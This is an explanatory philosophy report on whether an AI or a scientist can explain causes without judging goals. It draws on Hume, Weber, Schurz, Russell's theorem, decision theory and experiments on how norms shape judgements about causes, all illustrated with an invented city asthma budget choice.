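# Can causal explanation be separated from judgement about which goals matter?

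## The question and the terms it needs

This report uses "the separation claim" to mean that one can explain causes without judging which goals matter. Explaining an event causally means working out what produced it and what would have changed it, while judging a goal means deciding whether it deserves pursuit. Philosophers have argued since at least the eighteenth century over how far explaining depends on judging, and the question now arises for artificial intelligence too. An AI system might explain the causes of disease or poverty, and perhaps even assess what matters, and still leave people to decide which questions to pursue, what to build and what to value.

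In an invented city, several hundred children a year go to hospital with asthma. The council has the budget for one of two projects. A low-emission zone, which would keep older diesel vehicles off the streets, would prevent 120 admissions a year, 30 of them among children from the poorest district. Repairing damp housing would prevent 80 a year, 70 of them among children from that district. If an AI worked all this out and got every figure right, what would it have left undecided?

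It has apparently left open whether the council should prevent as many admissions as it can or put the poorest district first. The zone would prevent 40 more admissions in total, and the repairs would prevent 40 more in the poorest district. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel described a similar case in *Science and Human Values* (1960). He imagined people with a moral decision to make consulting Laplace's demon, a fictional intelligence that knows every law of nature and the state of the whole universe at one moment, and so can calculate its state at every other moment. The demon could describe the consequences of each option in full detail, but Hempel thought that the people would still have to decide which set of consequences was best.

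### Causal models and interventions

The AI's figures are about what would happen if the council acted, so they cannot be derived from a record of what usually occurs together. Suppose a survey finds that children in damp homes go to hospital with asthma more often. Damp may be the cause. But low income could put families into damp homes and, separately, into homes beside busy roads, where exhaust causes the asthma. Damp and asthma would then occur together in every survey, but repairing the damp would not prevent any asthma.

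A causal model commits itself to one of these stories. It is a set of variables with equations saying how each depends on the others, including what would happen if someone or something changed one of them from outside. A small one for the city might read:

- Exhaust = 10 − 6 × Zone
- Damp = 10 − 5 × Repairs
- Admissions = 200 + 20 × Exhaust + 16 × Damp

Zone and Repairs each equal 1 if the council pays for that project and 0 if it does not. Exhaust and Damp run on an arbitrary scale from 0 to 10. With neither project, the city has 560 admissions a year. The zone lowers exhaust to 4 and admissions to 440, a drop of 120. The repairs lower damp to 5 and admissions to 480, a drop of 80. A parallel set of equations for the poorest district would give the 30 and the 70.

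These equations are causal, and more than a summary of past records, because of how they handle interventions. An intervention changes one variable from outside and leaves the rest of the causal model as it was. To work out its effects, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) replaces the equation for that variable with its new value and solves the model again. If the prevailing wind shifts for a year and exhaust falls to 4 with no zone in force, the modeller replaces the first equation with Exhaust = 4. Admissions fall to 440, but Damp stays at 10 and Zone stays at 0, because the effects of an intervention run forward through the model and never back to the causes of the variable that changed. The wind shift counts as an intervention even though nobody planned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as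 an outside causal process with no essential connection to human action. This matters here because a definition of "cause" that relied on human action might have brought in human purposes from the start.

In a rival model, damp does nothing and low income accounts for the pattern. Both models can fit the same survey, but if the homes were repaired while incomes and addresses stayed the same, the first model predicts 80 fewer admissions and the rival predicts no change. Randomised trials can test such predictions. If the city drew lots to decide which damp homes to repair first, income would no longer influence which families had dry homes, and a sufficiently large difference in admissions between the two groups would be evidence that the repairs had worked. Explaining the admissions causally therefore means giving a model of this kind and saying which changes would have affected them.

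### Value judgements

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good, bad, important or ought to be done. For example, "The council ought to repair the homes" is a value judgement, but "Most residents think the council ought to repair the homes" is a claim about residents, which a poll could refute. Hempel similarly distinguished saying that killing is evil, which sets a standard of conduct, from saying that many religions condemn it as evil, which reports a fact. Social scientists routinely rely on this difference. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz points out in *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024) that they can study what a society values without making value judgements of their own.

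Some judgements sound evaluative but only estimate how well a case fits a category. A doctor who calls a child's asthma severe is making a judgement of this kind, and need not disapprove of anything. Ernest Nagel, in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry*, gave the example of anaemia, a reduced number of red blood cells. The word's meaning is clear enough, but its definition is not perfectly precise, so applying it to an animal takes judgement, though not approval or disapproval. Words that describe and evaluate at once, such as "cruel" or "neglect", are harder to sort. Philosophers call them thick terms.

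Scientists also value certain things in their theories, such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and fit with what they already accept. Someone fitting a curve to the city's exhaust and admissions data may have to give up some accuracy to get a simpler curve, and must judge whether the exchange is worth it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* calls these cognitive values, because philosophers tend to take them as signs that a theory is true. It contrasts them with contextual values, which are moral, political or personal values such as justice, pleasure and the conservation of nature. If preferring accurate theories counted as judging which goals matter, the separation claim would be trivially false, so the interesting dispute is about contextual values.

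One root of that dispute is a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume observed that writers on morality begin with statements about God or human affairs that use "is" and "is not", then switch without warning to statements that use "ought" and "ought not". He thought the change easy to miss and "of the last consequence". He wrote that an "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who introduces one should explain how it can follow from entirely different statements. In the city, the step would be from "the repairs would prevent 70 admissions in the poorest district" to "the council ought to pay for the repairs". Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* sums up a common reading in the slogan "No-Ought-From-Is", meaning that nobody can deduce a moral conclusion from premises that contain no moral words. It is less certain that Hume meant exactly this,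 and Elijah Millgram's *Hume on Practical Reasoning* calls the interpretation of the passage controversial.

The value-free ideal holds that contextual values, such as moral, political and personal ones, should not influence how scientists assess evidence and theories. It covers only the gathering of evidence and the acceptance of hypotheses. Nearly everyone accepts that contextual values help to determine which problems scientists study and what other people do with the results. A council can therefore fund asthma research out of concern for children without violating the ideal, but a researcher violates it if she overstates the benefits of the zone because she dislikes cars. Someone can hold the ideal while doubting that any scientist fully lives up to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "value-neutrality thesis" for the further claim that scientists could, at least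 in principle, keep contextual values out of gathering evidence and accepting hypotheses. The separation claim is closer to this thesis than to the ideal, since it too concerns what is possible.

### What "assess what matters" can mean

People who say an AI could assess what matters may have any of three abilities in mind. The least controversial is predicting what people value. The AI might forecast how each district would vote on the two projects, and its forecast would be right or wrong in the same way as a forecast of admissions.

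A second ability is saying what is best given a goal, which we can calculate exactly in this example. Let an admission prevented outside the poorest district count as 1, and one prevented inside it count as *w*. The zone prevents 90 admissions outside and 30 inside, so its value is 90 + 30*w*. The repairs prevent 10 outside and 70 inside, so their value is 10 + 70*w*. The two are equal when *w* = 2. Anyone who counts an admission from the poorest district more than twice as heavily as one from elsewhere should therefore choose the repairs, while the zone is better if *w* is below 2.

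This is a conditional value judgement, which states what is best for a given goal without endorsing the goal. Hempel held that such judgements amount to claims about means and ends, which researchers can test like any other claims. Schurz adds that the adviser must list the side effects along with the recommendation. A council member might accept "prevent the most admissions" as a goal until she learned what the zone would cost tradespeople who drive old vans.

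The third ability is judging which goals deserve pursuit. In the city's case, this means judging whether *w* ought to be 1, 2 or 5. Hempel called such judgements categorical because they do not depend on a further goal that the listener may or may not share. An AI could predict every vote correctly and calculate the break-even weight precisely without taking any view on what the weight should be. An AI that did judge the weight could still present its view as advice and let the council decide, but the goal would then be open because the AI or its developers chose not to impose its answer, not because it lacked one.

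### Three choices that might stay open

The phrase "leaving the goals open" is just as loose. It can refer to what to investigate, what to build or what to value, and a system might leave one of these open but not another.

A council can sometimes build without first agreeing on values. Suppose the repairs would instead prevent 130 admissions in all, still with 70 in the poorest district. They would then prevent more admissions than the zone, both in total and in the poorest district. Everyone who gave a child from that district at least as much weight as any other child would choose the repairs, so the council could start work without agreeing on *w*.

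Agreement on *w* also may not settle what to build. Suppose every admission counts the same, the repairs would certainly prevent 80 admissions, and the zone would prevent either 20 or 220 with equal odds. The zone prevents more on average, 120 to 80, but a cautious council that compares worst cases would pick the repairs, 80 to 20. Hempel observed that mathematical decision theories offer several rules like these, that the rules often select different options, and that adopting one is itself a valuation.

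The choice of what to investigate comes earlier. The AI knew about exhaust and damp because somebody had gathered data on them, and about hospital admissions because somebody had counted those and not, say, missed days of school. Nagel thought this harmless. He argued that a physiologist who studies how the body keeps a constant temperature has also picked a topic that interests human beings, and that this does not stop her from weighing the evidence properly. He may well be right about the evidence, but researchers have to choose a question before they can explain anything, and they face that choice more than once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Philip Kitcher stresses that they must keep deciding whether their results so far warrant continuing along the same line. An AI that chose its own questions could thus leave the value of *w* entirely to the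 council and still determine much of what the council would ever hear about.

The main positions on the separation claim, and on who or what should settle the goals, are these:

- Defenders of the separation claim, Schurz among them, hold that researchers can justify causal claims without relying on any moral, political or personal values.
- Some critics reply that to single out one condition as *the* cause of an outcome is already to apply a norm, meaning a standard of what is usual or of what ought to be done.
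- Values may instead enter with the comparison an explainer draws, the variables she includes and the words she uses, thick terms among them.
- Another objection, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Rudner, is that nobody can accept a causal claim as well enough supported without judging how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem that philosophers discuss under the name of inductive risk.
- On a more ambitious view, what matters is itself something that inquiry could discover, so that a good enough explainer might find out the right goals too.
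- Finally, one can hold that people should choose the goals even if an AI could judge them well.

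## The case that causes and goals can be kept apart

Two council members can accept every figure the AI gives them and still vote for different projects. Defenders of the separation claim think this can happen without either member misunderstanding the causes of asthma, and they have three main arguments. The first is that no statement about what ought to be done follows logically from the facts alone. The second, which the German sociologist Max Weber made in the early twentieth century, is that scientists can tell people how to reach a goal and what they would have to give up for it, but cannot choose the goal for them. The third is that causal knowledge and goals are separate factors in decision theory's calculations.

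### Why no "ought" follows from "is" alone

On the common reading of Hume's passage, purely descriptive premises never entail a conclusion about what ought to be done. Premises entail a conclusion if it cannot be false when they are all true. Stated this simply, Hume's claim is wrong. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior, himself a New Zealander, published counterexamples that need little more than the word "or". Charles Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell, presents the best known of them as a pair of arguments, which run roughly as follows:

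- The English often drink tea. Therefore, either the English often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- The English do not often drink tea. Either they often drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Therefore, all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Both arguments are valid, so Hume's claim fails whether or not the sentence containing "or" is a moral one. If it is, the first argument derives a moral conclusion from a fact about tea. If it is not, the second argument derives a moral conclusion from two premises that are not moral.

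Brown points out in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the dilemma depends on every sentence being either moral or non-moral. Greg Restall and Gillian Russell had tried to escape it by putting mixed sentences in neither class. But their theorem then did not cover sentences such as "If the repairs would help the poorest district most, the council ought to pay for them", which are the kind a council would want to derive. Another difficulty is that many philosophers accept that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. If no available measure would bring the city's asthma admissions to zero, it follows that the council has no duty to bring them to zero, which looks like a moral conclusion from a causal premise. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, raised a related case, in which "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory".

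Russell, in *How to Prove Hume's Law* (2022), repairs the claim by asking whether a sentence could become false if the standards changed but the facts did not. Her formal models contain a set of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, and mark some of them as the best. "The council ought to repair the homes" is true in a model if the council repairs them in every one of the best worlds. Russell defines a sentence as normative if it can be turned from true to false by changing only which worlds are marked as best. "The council ought to repair the homes" is normative because the worlds marked as best could instead be ones in which the council builds the zone. "The city had 560 admissions last year" is not normative, because it stays true whichever worlds are marked as best.

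Her theorem is that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion, unless every model that makes the premises true also makes the conclusion true whichever worlds are marked as best. Suppose that this exception does not apply. Then there is a model in which the premises are true, and changing which of its worlds are marked as best can make the conclusion false. The premises are not normative, so they stay true after the change. The premises are then true and the conclusion false, so the premises do not entail it.

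Prior's first argument falls under the exception because, as long as the English often drink tea, the sentence with "or" is true whatever the standards are. The two premises of his second argument are jointly normative because, given that the English do not often drink tea, the sentence with "or" is true only if New Zealanders ought to be shot. The case of the impossible goal also falls under the exception, because if no possible world has zero admissions, no choice of best worlds can include a world with zero admissions.

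Russell's most useful result for the separation claim is that any normative sentence the facts entail holds under every standard that the model allows. This limits the exception. Facts can rule out impossible goals, but they cannot entail the answer to a question on which two such standards disagree. The choice between the zone and the repairs is such a question, since a member who sets *w* at 1 and a member who sets it at 5 can agree on all the facts.

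The theorem concerns only deduction, and people know a great deal that they cannot deduce. Russell derives similar barriers between the past and the future, and between particular cases and generalisations. No record of past admissions entails that damp will cause asthma next winter, but researchers can have excellent evidence that it will. Pigden therefore denies that the theorem supports the view that value claims are neither true nor false, since nobody draws that conclusion about generalisations. He also thinks the theorem is compatible with moral facts depending on other facts. Perhaps two cities alike in every other respect would have to be alike in what their councils ought to do, but the principle connecting the facts to the duty would still not be a truth of logic. *In defense of the gap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that moral realists, who hold that some moral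 claims are objectively true, can still use abduction, which means inferring whatever best explains the evidence. An AI could also try to reach moral claims by abduction.

The theorem also assumes that its premises are non-normative, so it cannot show that a particular causal claim is non-normative. If calling exhaust *the* cause of the admissions involved applying a norm, the truth of the claim would vary with the standards, making the claim normative by Russell's definition. The separation claim requires both that goals do not follow from causes and that people can state the causes without relying on goals, and the logical argument shows only the first.

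### What scientists can tell someone who has to choose

Weber reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what social scientists do. In 1904 he and two colleagues took over a German journal. Most of its regular contributors wanted to improve workers' lives and also to do science. In *Objectivity in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904), Weber explained how they could do both.

A scientist can tell someone whether a given means is likely to achieve her goal and, if no available means would, that pursuing it makes no sense in present circumstances. He can predict the side effects, and so tell her how pursuing the goal would harm other things she values. He can also work out which ideals lie behind her goal and whether they are consistent. Suppose a council member says that every child counts equally and then votes for the repairs. Counting every child equally favours the zone, by 120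 admissions to 80, so an AI could point out that she must also be relying on some other standard. Weber thought that making such standards explicit was the most that a scientific treatment of values could achieve. He wrote that "an empirical science cannot tell anyone what he should do", so the person who has to act must make the choice and take responsibility for it.

Some questions that sound technical also require value judgements. In *The Meaning of Ethical Neutrality in Sociology and Economics*, Weber (1917) listed how far an end justifies unavoidable means, how much unwanted side effects should count, and how to settle a conflict between ends. He especially criticized the idea that a compromise is more scientific than the positions on either side of it. If one faction on the council set *w* at 1 and another set it at 5, an AI that recommended 3 would be making a value judgement as much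 as either faction.

Agreement does not turn a goal into a fact either. Weber accepted that people could take a goal as settled and then discuss the means as a purely empirical matter, but he noticed that they often understood the goal differently. Everyone on the council may want to "reduce childhood asthma", while some mean the city's total and others mean the poorest district. Weber also warned that a speaker can push a preference very effectively by appearing only to present the facts. An AI that reported only the city-wide totals, all of them accurate, would still be making a case for the zone.

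Weber's critics objected that scientists are already evaluating when they choose a topic. He answered by distinguishing value relevance from value judgement. A topic has value relevance if it bears on something that people care about, and this is why anyone studies it. He even thought that an event counts as "economic" only because investigators take an interest in a certain side of it. But once they have chosen what to look at, their proofs should convince people who do not share their values. His example was a reader in China, who might accept every step in an analysis of a European ideal and still reject the ideal. He also thought that an anarchist could make a good professor of law, because someone who rejects the law's authority may notice assumptions that others take for granted. In the city, the council investigates asthma because it cares about children. A landlord who cares only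 about his repair bills should get the same number of admissions when he checks the calculation.

Weber's position is now unpopular among social scientists, but Hammersley (2017) argues that it is mostly sound and that people rejected it largely because they misunderstood it. Schurz defends the distinction with an idea from causal modelling. A direct cause screens off an indirect one if, once we know the direct cause, knowing the indirect one doesn't help us predict the effect. Schurz thinks values affect the choice of research method only through the research question, so a precise question screens them off. A drug company may pay for a study of which antidepressants work best because it hopes to sell them, but the best method of answering that question doesn't depend on who pays. If the drugs do little for some types of depression, a rigorous study will show this.

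This seems right about method. Screening off protects the answer to a question from the motives of whoever asked it, but it doesn't stop those motives from influencing which questions get asked. For example, a study that compares antidepressants with each other and with a placebo cannot show that talking therapy works better, and the company's interests may be why nobody included therapy.

### Deriving a means from an end

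Schurz argues that an expert who may not choose goals can still give advice by making what he calls hypothetical value judgements. These are conditional value judgements whose goal comes from the people receiving the advice. He allows an expert to derive a means from a goal only if the means is necessary, so that nobody could achieve the goal without it, or optimal, so that it is the best way of achieving the goal once side effects are taken into account. If someone wants fresh air in a room, some opening to the outside is necessary, and the window is the optimal one. Knocking a hole in the wall would also let in fresh air, but she has no reason to do that if she can open a window.

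For a necessary means, the derivation goes like this:

- Premise: in practice, nobody can achieve A without B.
- Conclusion: if A ought to be achieved, B ought to be achieved.

The premise is an ordinary empirical claim. The conclusion contains "ought" in both halves, so it commits the expert to B only if she is committed to A. The step from premise to conclusion relies on what Schurz calls a bridge principle, which connects facts with obligations. He proved, for a wide class of formal logics, that bridge principles of this kind do not introduce a goal unnoticed. Combined with descriptive premises, they never yield an unconditional "ought", apart from trivial ones about things that the premises already make certain or impossible.

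The derivation works only if the listener accepts A overall, including everything it brings about. Keeping a promise is good in itself, but if keeping it would cause someone's death, it follows that the promise should be broken, not that the death is acceptable. The condition "if you accept A overall" already covers side effects, but Schurz wants experts to list them anyway, because most people do not distinguish between valuing something in itself and valuing it overall, and might agree to A too quickly.

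Optimal means need more care, because "optimal" is an evaluative word and cannot stay in an empirical premise. Schurz puts only the possible means and their side effects in the premise and moves the evaluation into the conditional: *if* you accept this goal, and *if* you weigh the benefits and drawbacks in this way, then you should choose this means. In the asthma example, either project would reduce admissions without the other, so neither is a necessary means. An adviser therefore cannot derive the zone or the repairs from "reduce admissions" alone. She also has to assume a way of weighing the results, here a value for *w*.

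If the public disagrees about the weighing, Schurz recommends working out the best policy for each of several weightings and presenting them as alternatives. He contrasts two statements on Covid-19 by the Leopoldina, Germany's national academy of sciences. In December 2020 it called a hard lockdown absolutely necessary from a scientific point of view. Schurz considers this a fallacy because it derives an "ought" from facts, and complains that the academy had not compared costs with benefits. In November 2021 it offered two options, a strict lockdown for everyone or restrictions on contact for unvaccinated people only. People who preferred the second could disagree with the academy's preference without denying any of its science.

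This leaves open whether scientists could discover which goals are right. Schurz acknowledges that the gap between "is" and "ought" is compatible with a separate science of values. He therefore adds a premise, that value judgements depend on subjective interests or intuitions and nobody can justify them as objectively as empirical claims. Moral realists may reject that premise, while emotivists, who think that moral judgements express feelings, have their own reasons for accepting it. But the method of conditional advice does not depend on who is right, because even an adviser who knew the correct value of *w* could tell the council what would be best at each value and let it choose.

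### Separating probabilities from utilities

Decision theory puts the same division of labour into a formula. The expected utility of an action *a* is a sum over all its possible outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | do(*a*)) × U(*o*)

P(*o* | do(*a*)) is the probability that *o* would happen if someone intervened to carry out *a*. The word "do" marks an intervention, so estimating this probability requires a causal model, not just a survey. U(*o*), the utility of the outcome, measures how good it is by the chooser's standards. U gives an outcome the same value however it came about, so causal knowledge affects only the probability. Some philosophers add that a causal model contains all the causal information anyone needs for prediction and deliberation, even if it never singles out one factor as *the* cause.

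In the simplest version of the asthma example, each project has one outcome with probability 1, so its expected utility equals its earlier score, 90 + 30*w* for the zone and 10 + 70*w* for the repairs. An AI can report that the higher-scoring project changes at *w* = 2 without recommending a weight.

The two factors are easier to tell apart if the causes are uncertain. Suppose there is a probability *q* that damp has no effect on asthma, in which case the repairs would prevent nothing, and suppose that the zone's figures are the same either way. The repairs then score (1 − *q*) × (10 + 70*w*), and the break-even weight rises with *q*:

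| Probability that damp has no effect (*q*) | The repairs are better if *w* is above |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 4.4 |
| 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 0.5 | 17.0 |
| 0.6 | (never better) |

A council member who sets *w* at 3 should prefer the repairs if *q* is 0.1 and the zone if it is 0.2. If new evidence about damp changes her vote, she has changed her mind about what causes asthma but still cares about the poorest district as much as before. A colleague who raises *w* from 1 to 5 while *q* is 0 also changes his vote, but without revising any probability. Once *q* reaches 4/7, or about 0.57, the zone scores higher at every weight. Causal evidence can therefore sometimes end a disagreement about what to do while people still disagree about values.

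Schurz works through a similar calculation for earthquakes. Suppose seismologists estimate a 5 per cent chance of a strong earthquake. Leaving home brings a modest but certain loss, and staying brings a much larger one if the earthquake comes. A resident who wants to minimise her expected losses should leave if she thinks being caught at home would be more than 20 times as bad as leaving. The seismologists can publish the 5 per cent estimate and explain the factor of 20. Schurz expects people to differ even over small risks. For example, a mother might take her children away, while a farmer might stay with his livestock.

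The formula shows that one can write P and U separately, but not that one can work out P without considering U. An AI with a limited research budget, for example, would have to decide whether to study damp or exhaust. The value of information, the expected gain from learning something before deciding, depends on U as well as P.

### What the case assumes

The sum runs over outcomes that somebody has already described. The city describes them with two numbers, admissions prevented inside the poorest district and outside it. A child who wheezes all winter but never goes to hospital isn't counted in either number, so no value of *w* can give her any weight unless the council first changes the description.

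The comparison also depends on which options somebody has listed. Suppose that for the same money the city could open an asthma clinic, which would prevent 60 admissions in the poorest district and 60 elsewhere. It would score 60 + 60*w*. The zone would now be best if *w* was below 1, the clinic between 1 and 5, and the repairs above 5. At *w* = 2, where the zone and the repairs tie on 150, the clinic scores 180. An AI that had never considered a clinic could correctly calculate the break-even weight of 2 and still direct the council's attention to a choice between the zone and the repairs that the council had no reason to make.

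Finally, somebody has to accept the estimates. The figure of 120 admissions comes from a causal model, and a person or an AI judged that the evidence for that model was good enough to use. Reporting a 10 per cent chance that damp is harmless makes the uncertainty explicit, but somebody had to accept that estimate too before the council could put it into the formula.

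## Singling out one cause among many

Every event has countless causes. Suppose a child has an asthma attack that would not have happened without both the damp in her bedroom and the exhaust from the road outside. It also depended on oxygen in the air, her parents' decision to rent that flat and the invention of the diesel engine. Hardly anyone would mention all of these. If the landlord had broken the housing code by ignoring a leak, and the drivers had broken no rules, many people would say that the landlord's neglect caused the attack. Their answer seems to rely on a norm about what landlords ought to do. If singling out a cause always relies on such a norm, people cannot explain causes without judging what ought to be done, and the separation claim is false.

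### Whether selection belongs to causation

The traditional reply is that picking out one cause has nothing to do with causation itself. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) cite three philosophers who held this view. John Stuart Mill held that the "real cause, is the whole of these antecedents", and that nobody has a right to call one of them alone the cause. David Lewis noted that people single out one cause as "the" cause, but said he had nothing to say about such "invidious discrimination". Ned Hall pointed out that people blame a forest fire on lightning and leave out the oxygen and the dry wood, though a complete list of causes would include both. On this view, the landlord's neglect, the exhaust and the oxygen are all equally causes of the attack.

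Hitchcock and Knobe accept much of this. They distinguish causal structure, which a causal model describes, from judgements about which event actually caused an outcome. They concede that causal structure is enough for prediction and rational deliberation, so neither requires singling out one cause. This concession is large because every figure the council has for the zone and the repairs comes from causal structure.

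After building a causal model and before singling out "the" cause, we have to work out which events contributed on a particular occasion. In Hitchcock and Knobe's example, Assassin poisons Victim's drink while Backup stands by, ready to poison it if Assassin does not. Victim would have died even without Assassin's poison, so the test of asking what would have happened otherwise fails to identify Assassin as a cause. Some philosophers repair the test by comparing the case with a more normal one that has no second poisoner, which brings in a norm. A definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, set out in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025), handles this case without a norm. It counts an event as a cause if changing it would have changed the outcome while some other variables kept their actual values. Backup did not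 in fact poison the drink. If we hold that fixed and remove Assassin's poison, Victim lives, so Assassin's act was a cause. Philosophers still disagree about whether every case can be handled without norms, but the experiments on norms mostly concern the next step, in which people single out one contributing cause.

### The missing pens

Hitchcock and Knobe think that singling out a cause is useful because it directs attention to a suitable target for intervention. Their main evidence is a short invented story from an experiment that Knobe and Fraser published in 2008. The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors should buy their own. In practice both groups take pens, despite the receptionist's repeated reminders. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take one. Later that day the receptionist has to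 take an important message but finds no pens left.

Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Those who saw "Professor Smith caused the problem" gave an average rating of 5.2, and those who saw "The administrative assistant caused the problem" gave 2.8. If either person had left a pen, the receptionist would have had one, so the two acts play the same causal role. The second group on average disagreed that the assistant caused the problem, although nobody asked them to compare her with the professor.

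Both groups of staff usually took pens, so the difference probably does not come from how common each act was. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two later studies that support this. In one, the rule allowed professors to take pens too, and participants were significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In the other, assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were not allowed to but always took them. Participants still tended to name the professor as the cause, even though the professor's forbidden act was statistically normal.

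Hitchcock and Knobe explain the ratings by arguing that when something abnormal happens, people tend to imagine something more normal in its place. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave participants a story about a Mr Jones who died in a collision on his way home, and asked them to complete his family's thought "if only...". Participants who read that Jones had left work early tended to wish he had left at his regular time, while those who read that he had taken a scenic route tended to wish he had taken his usual one. In the same way, someone who reads about the pens imagines the professor not taking one, sees that this would have prevented the problem, and names him as the cause. There would also have been no problem if the assistant had not taken a pen, but few readers think of that.

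People have good reasons to think about alternatives in this way. A student who fails a test after a night of drinking would have avoided the F if she had stayed sober or if a lion had eaten her teacher, but only the first thought will help her next time. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that changing whatever was statistically unusual tends to work in future cases too, because the usual circumstances will recur. If someone behaved wrongly, stopping him is better than inconveniencing someone who behaved well. A similar argument applies to organisations and machines. In another vignette, Lauren should oil a factory's machines, Jane should not, and a machine breaks down because Lauren forgets. Having Jane oil it would also have prevented the breakdown, but might have disrupted whatever else she was doing. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants gave an average rating of 3.34 to the claim that Lauren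 caused the breakdown and 0.37 to the same claim about Jane.

Hitchcock and Knobe claim only that people's criteria tend to pick good targets, not that being a good target is one of the criteria. They admit that the criteria will sometimes pick a poor one. Suppose that damp in the city's rented homes breaches the housing code, while old diesel vehicles are legal and common. People would then tend to say that negligent landlords cause the city's asthma, which suggests paying for the repairs. But a council that counted every child equally would do better with the zone, so following the norm about landlords would lead it away from its own goal.

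### A measure of causal strength

Icard and colleagues turned the idea about alternatives into a measure of how strongly people will regard an act as a cause. The measure builds on Icard and Knobe's proposal in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (2016) that people imagine alternatives partly at random but imagine normal ones more often. Let *p* be how normal the act in question is, from 0 to 1, and *q* how normal the other act is. A rule against an act lowers its normality value even if people do it often.

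For an outcome that needs both acts, the calculation has two parts:

- With probability 1 − *p*, a person imagines that the act did not happen and asks whether the outcome would still have occurred. It needed both acts, so it would not have, and the act scores 1.
- With probability *p*, she imagines that the act did happen and asks whether this would have been enough. It would have been enough only if the other act happened too, which she imagines with probability *q*, so on average the act scores *q*.

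The total is therefore:

Causal strength = (1 − *p*) + *pq*

Suppose that in the pen vignette the forbidden act has a normality of 0.1 and the permitted one 0.9. The professor's score is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, and the assistant's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. These scores are in the same order as the ratings of 5.2 and 2.8, but we can't compare their sizes because nobody measured the normality values.

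The formula also implies that an act will seem less of a cause if the *other* act is abnormal. In an experiment that Icard and colleagues describe, Alex wins a board game only if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than 2. He gets heads and rolls a 12. The coin's score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99. In a second version, the dice have to total more than 11, which happens once in 36 rolls, and the coin's score falls to about 0.51. Participants were less willing in this version to say that Alex won because of the coin.

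The calculation changes if either act would be enough by itself. Removing one act then leaves the outcome in place and scores 0, while adding it is always sufficient and scores 1, so the total is *p*. The other act's normality should no longer matter, and experiments have found that it doesn't. An abnormal act should now seem *less* of a cause than a normal one, a prediction that Icard and colleagues derived from the measure and confirmed in two studies. The result supports their account, because a simple wish to blame rule-breakers would presumably raise a rule-breaker's rating in both kinds of case.

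The child's attack needed both the damp and the exhaust. The formula gives the scores below for this case if conduct that breaks a rule has a normality of 0.1 and other conduct has 0.9.

| Rules in force | Landlord's neglect | Drivers' exhaust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Housing code only | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Low-emission zone only | 0.19 | 0.99 |
| Both | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neither | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The causal model is the same in every row. An AI that named the highest-scoring act as "the" cause would change its answer when the council changed the rules, even though it had learned nothing new about asthma.

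### Whether the ratings are about causes at all

Norms may change what people say about causes without being part of the concept of a cause. In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) compare several explanations of this effect, using the example of a collision. Mark is rollerblading on a footpath when a cat startles Lauren, who steps in front of him. Most participants say that the cat caused the accident, but if a rule forbids rollerblading there, most say that Mark caused it.

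Samland and Waldmann think the word "cause" is ambiguous. On their view, people who say that Mark caused the accident mean that he is accountable for it, and they may agree with everyone else about how the collision happened.

Hitchcock and Knobe had tried to exclude explanations of this sort by finding cases in which somebody or something breaks a norm but nobody deserves blame. Their study had 3,422 participants, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In one vignette, a patient receives a drug only if both a pharmacist and a doctor sign for it. Both sign, though the doctor violates hospital policy by doing so, and the patient recovers. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants gave an average of 3.9 to the claim that the doctor's decision caused the recovery and 2.5 to the same claim about the pharmacist's. In another vignette, a machine short-circuits because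 a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery, though only the black one should. Participants gave an average of 4.9 to the claim that the red wire caused the short circuit and 2.7 to the same claim about the black one. The philosophers showed the same pattern.

The wire case is the stronger evidence, since nobody can hold a wire accountable. The doctor's rating of 3.9 is just below the midpoint of the scale, so participants as a whole did not agree that he caused the recovery. According to Güver and Kneer, Kirfel and Phillips also found that people who unknowingly break a norm do not seem more of a cause than people who keep it. That fits the accountability reading, though Kirfel and Phillips think ignorance makes the act seem less abnormal.

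People may also understand the question correctly but let their wish to blame someone bias their answer. In a 1992 study by Mark Alicke, participants considered a speeding driver more of a cause of a crash if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than if he was hiding an anniversary present. Justin Sytsma thinks that in ordinary speech "caused" means something close to "is responsible for". He replied that participants also thought the man with the cocaine was a worse driver. A driver's ability is relevant to his responsibility, so on Sytsma's view they were using "caused" properly.

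Güver and Kneer therefore tested norms that should have no bearing on responsibility. Some were sensible but unrelated to the harm, such as a rule that rollerbladers must wear helmets, which wouldn't protect a pedestrian. Others were silly, such as a rule that nobody may rollerblade on the path in a grey shirt. In five preregistered experiments, the 2,688 participants still tended to see people who broke such rules as more of a cause of the harm. Participants' beliefs about what the rule-breaker knew, wanted or should have foreseen could not explain the effect.

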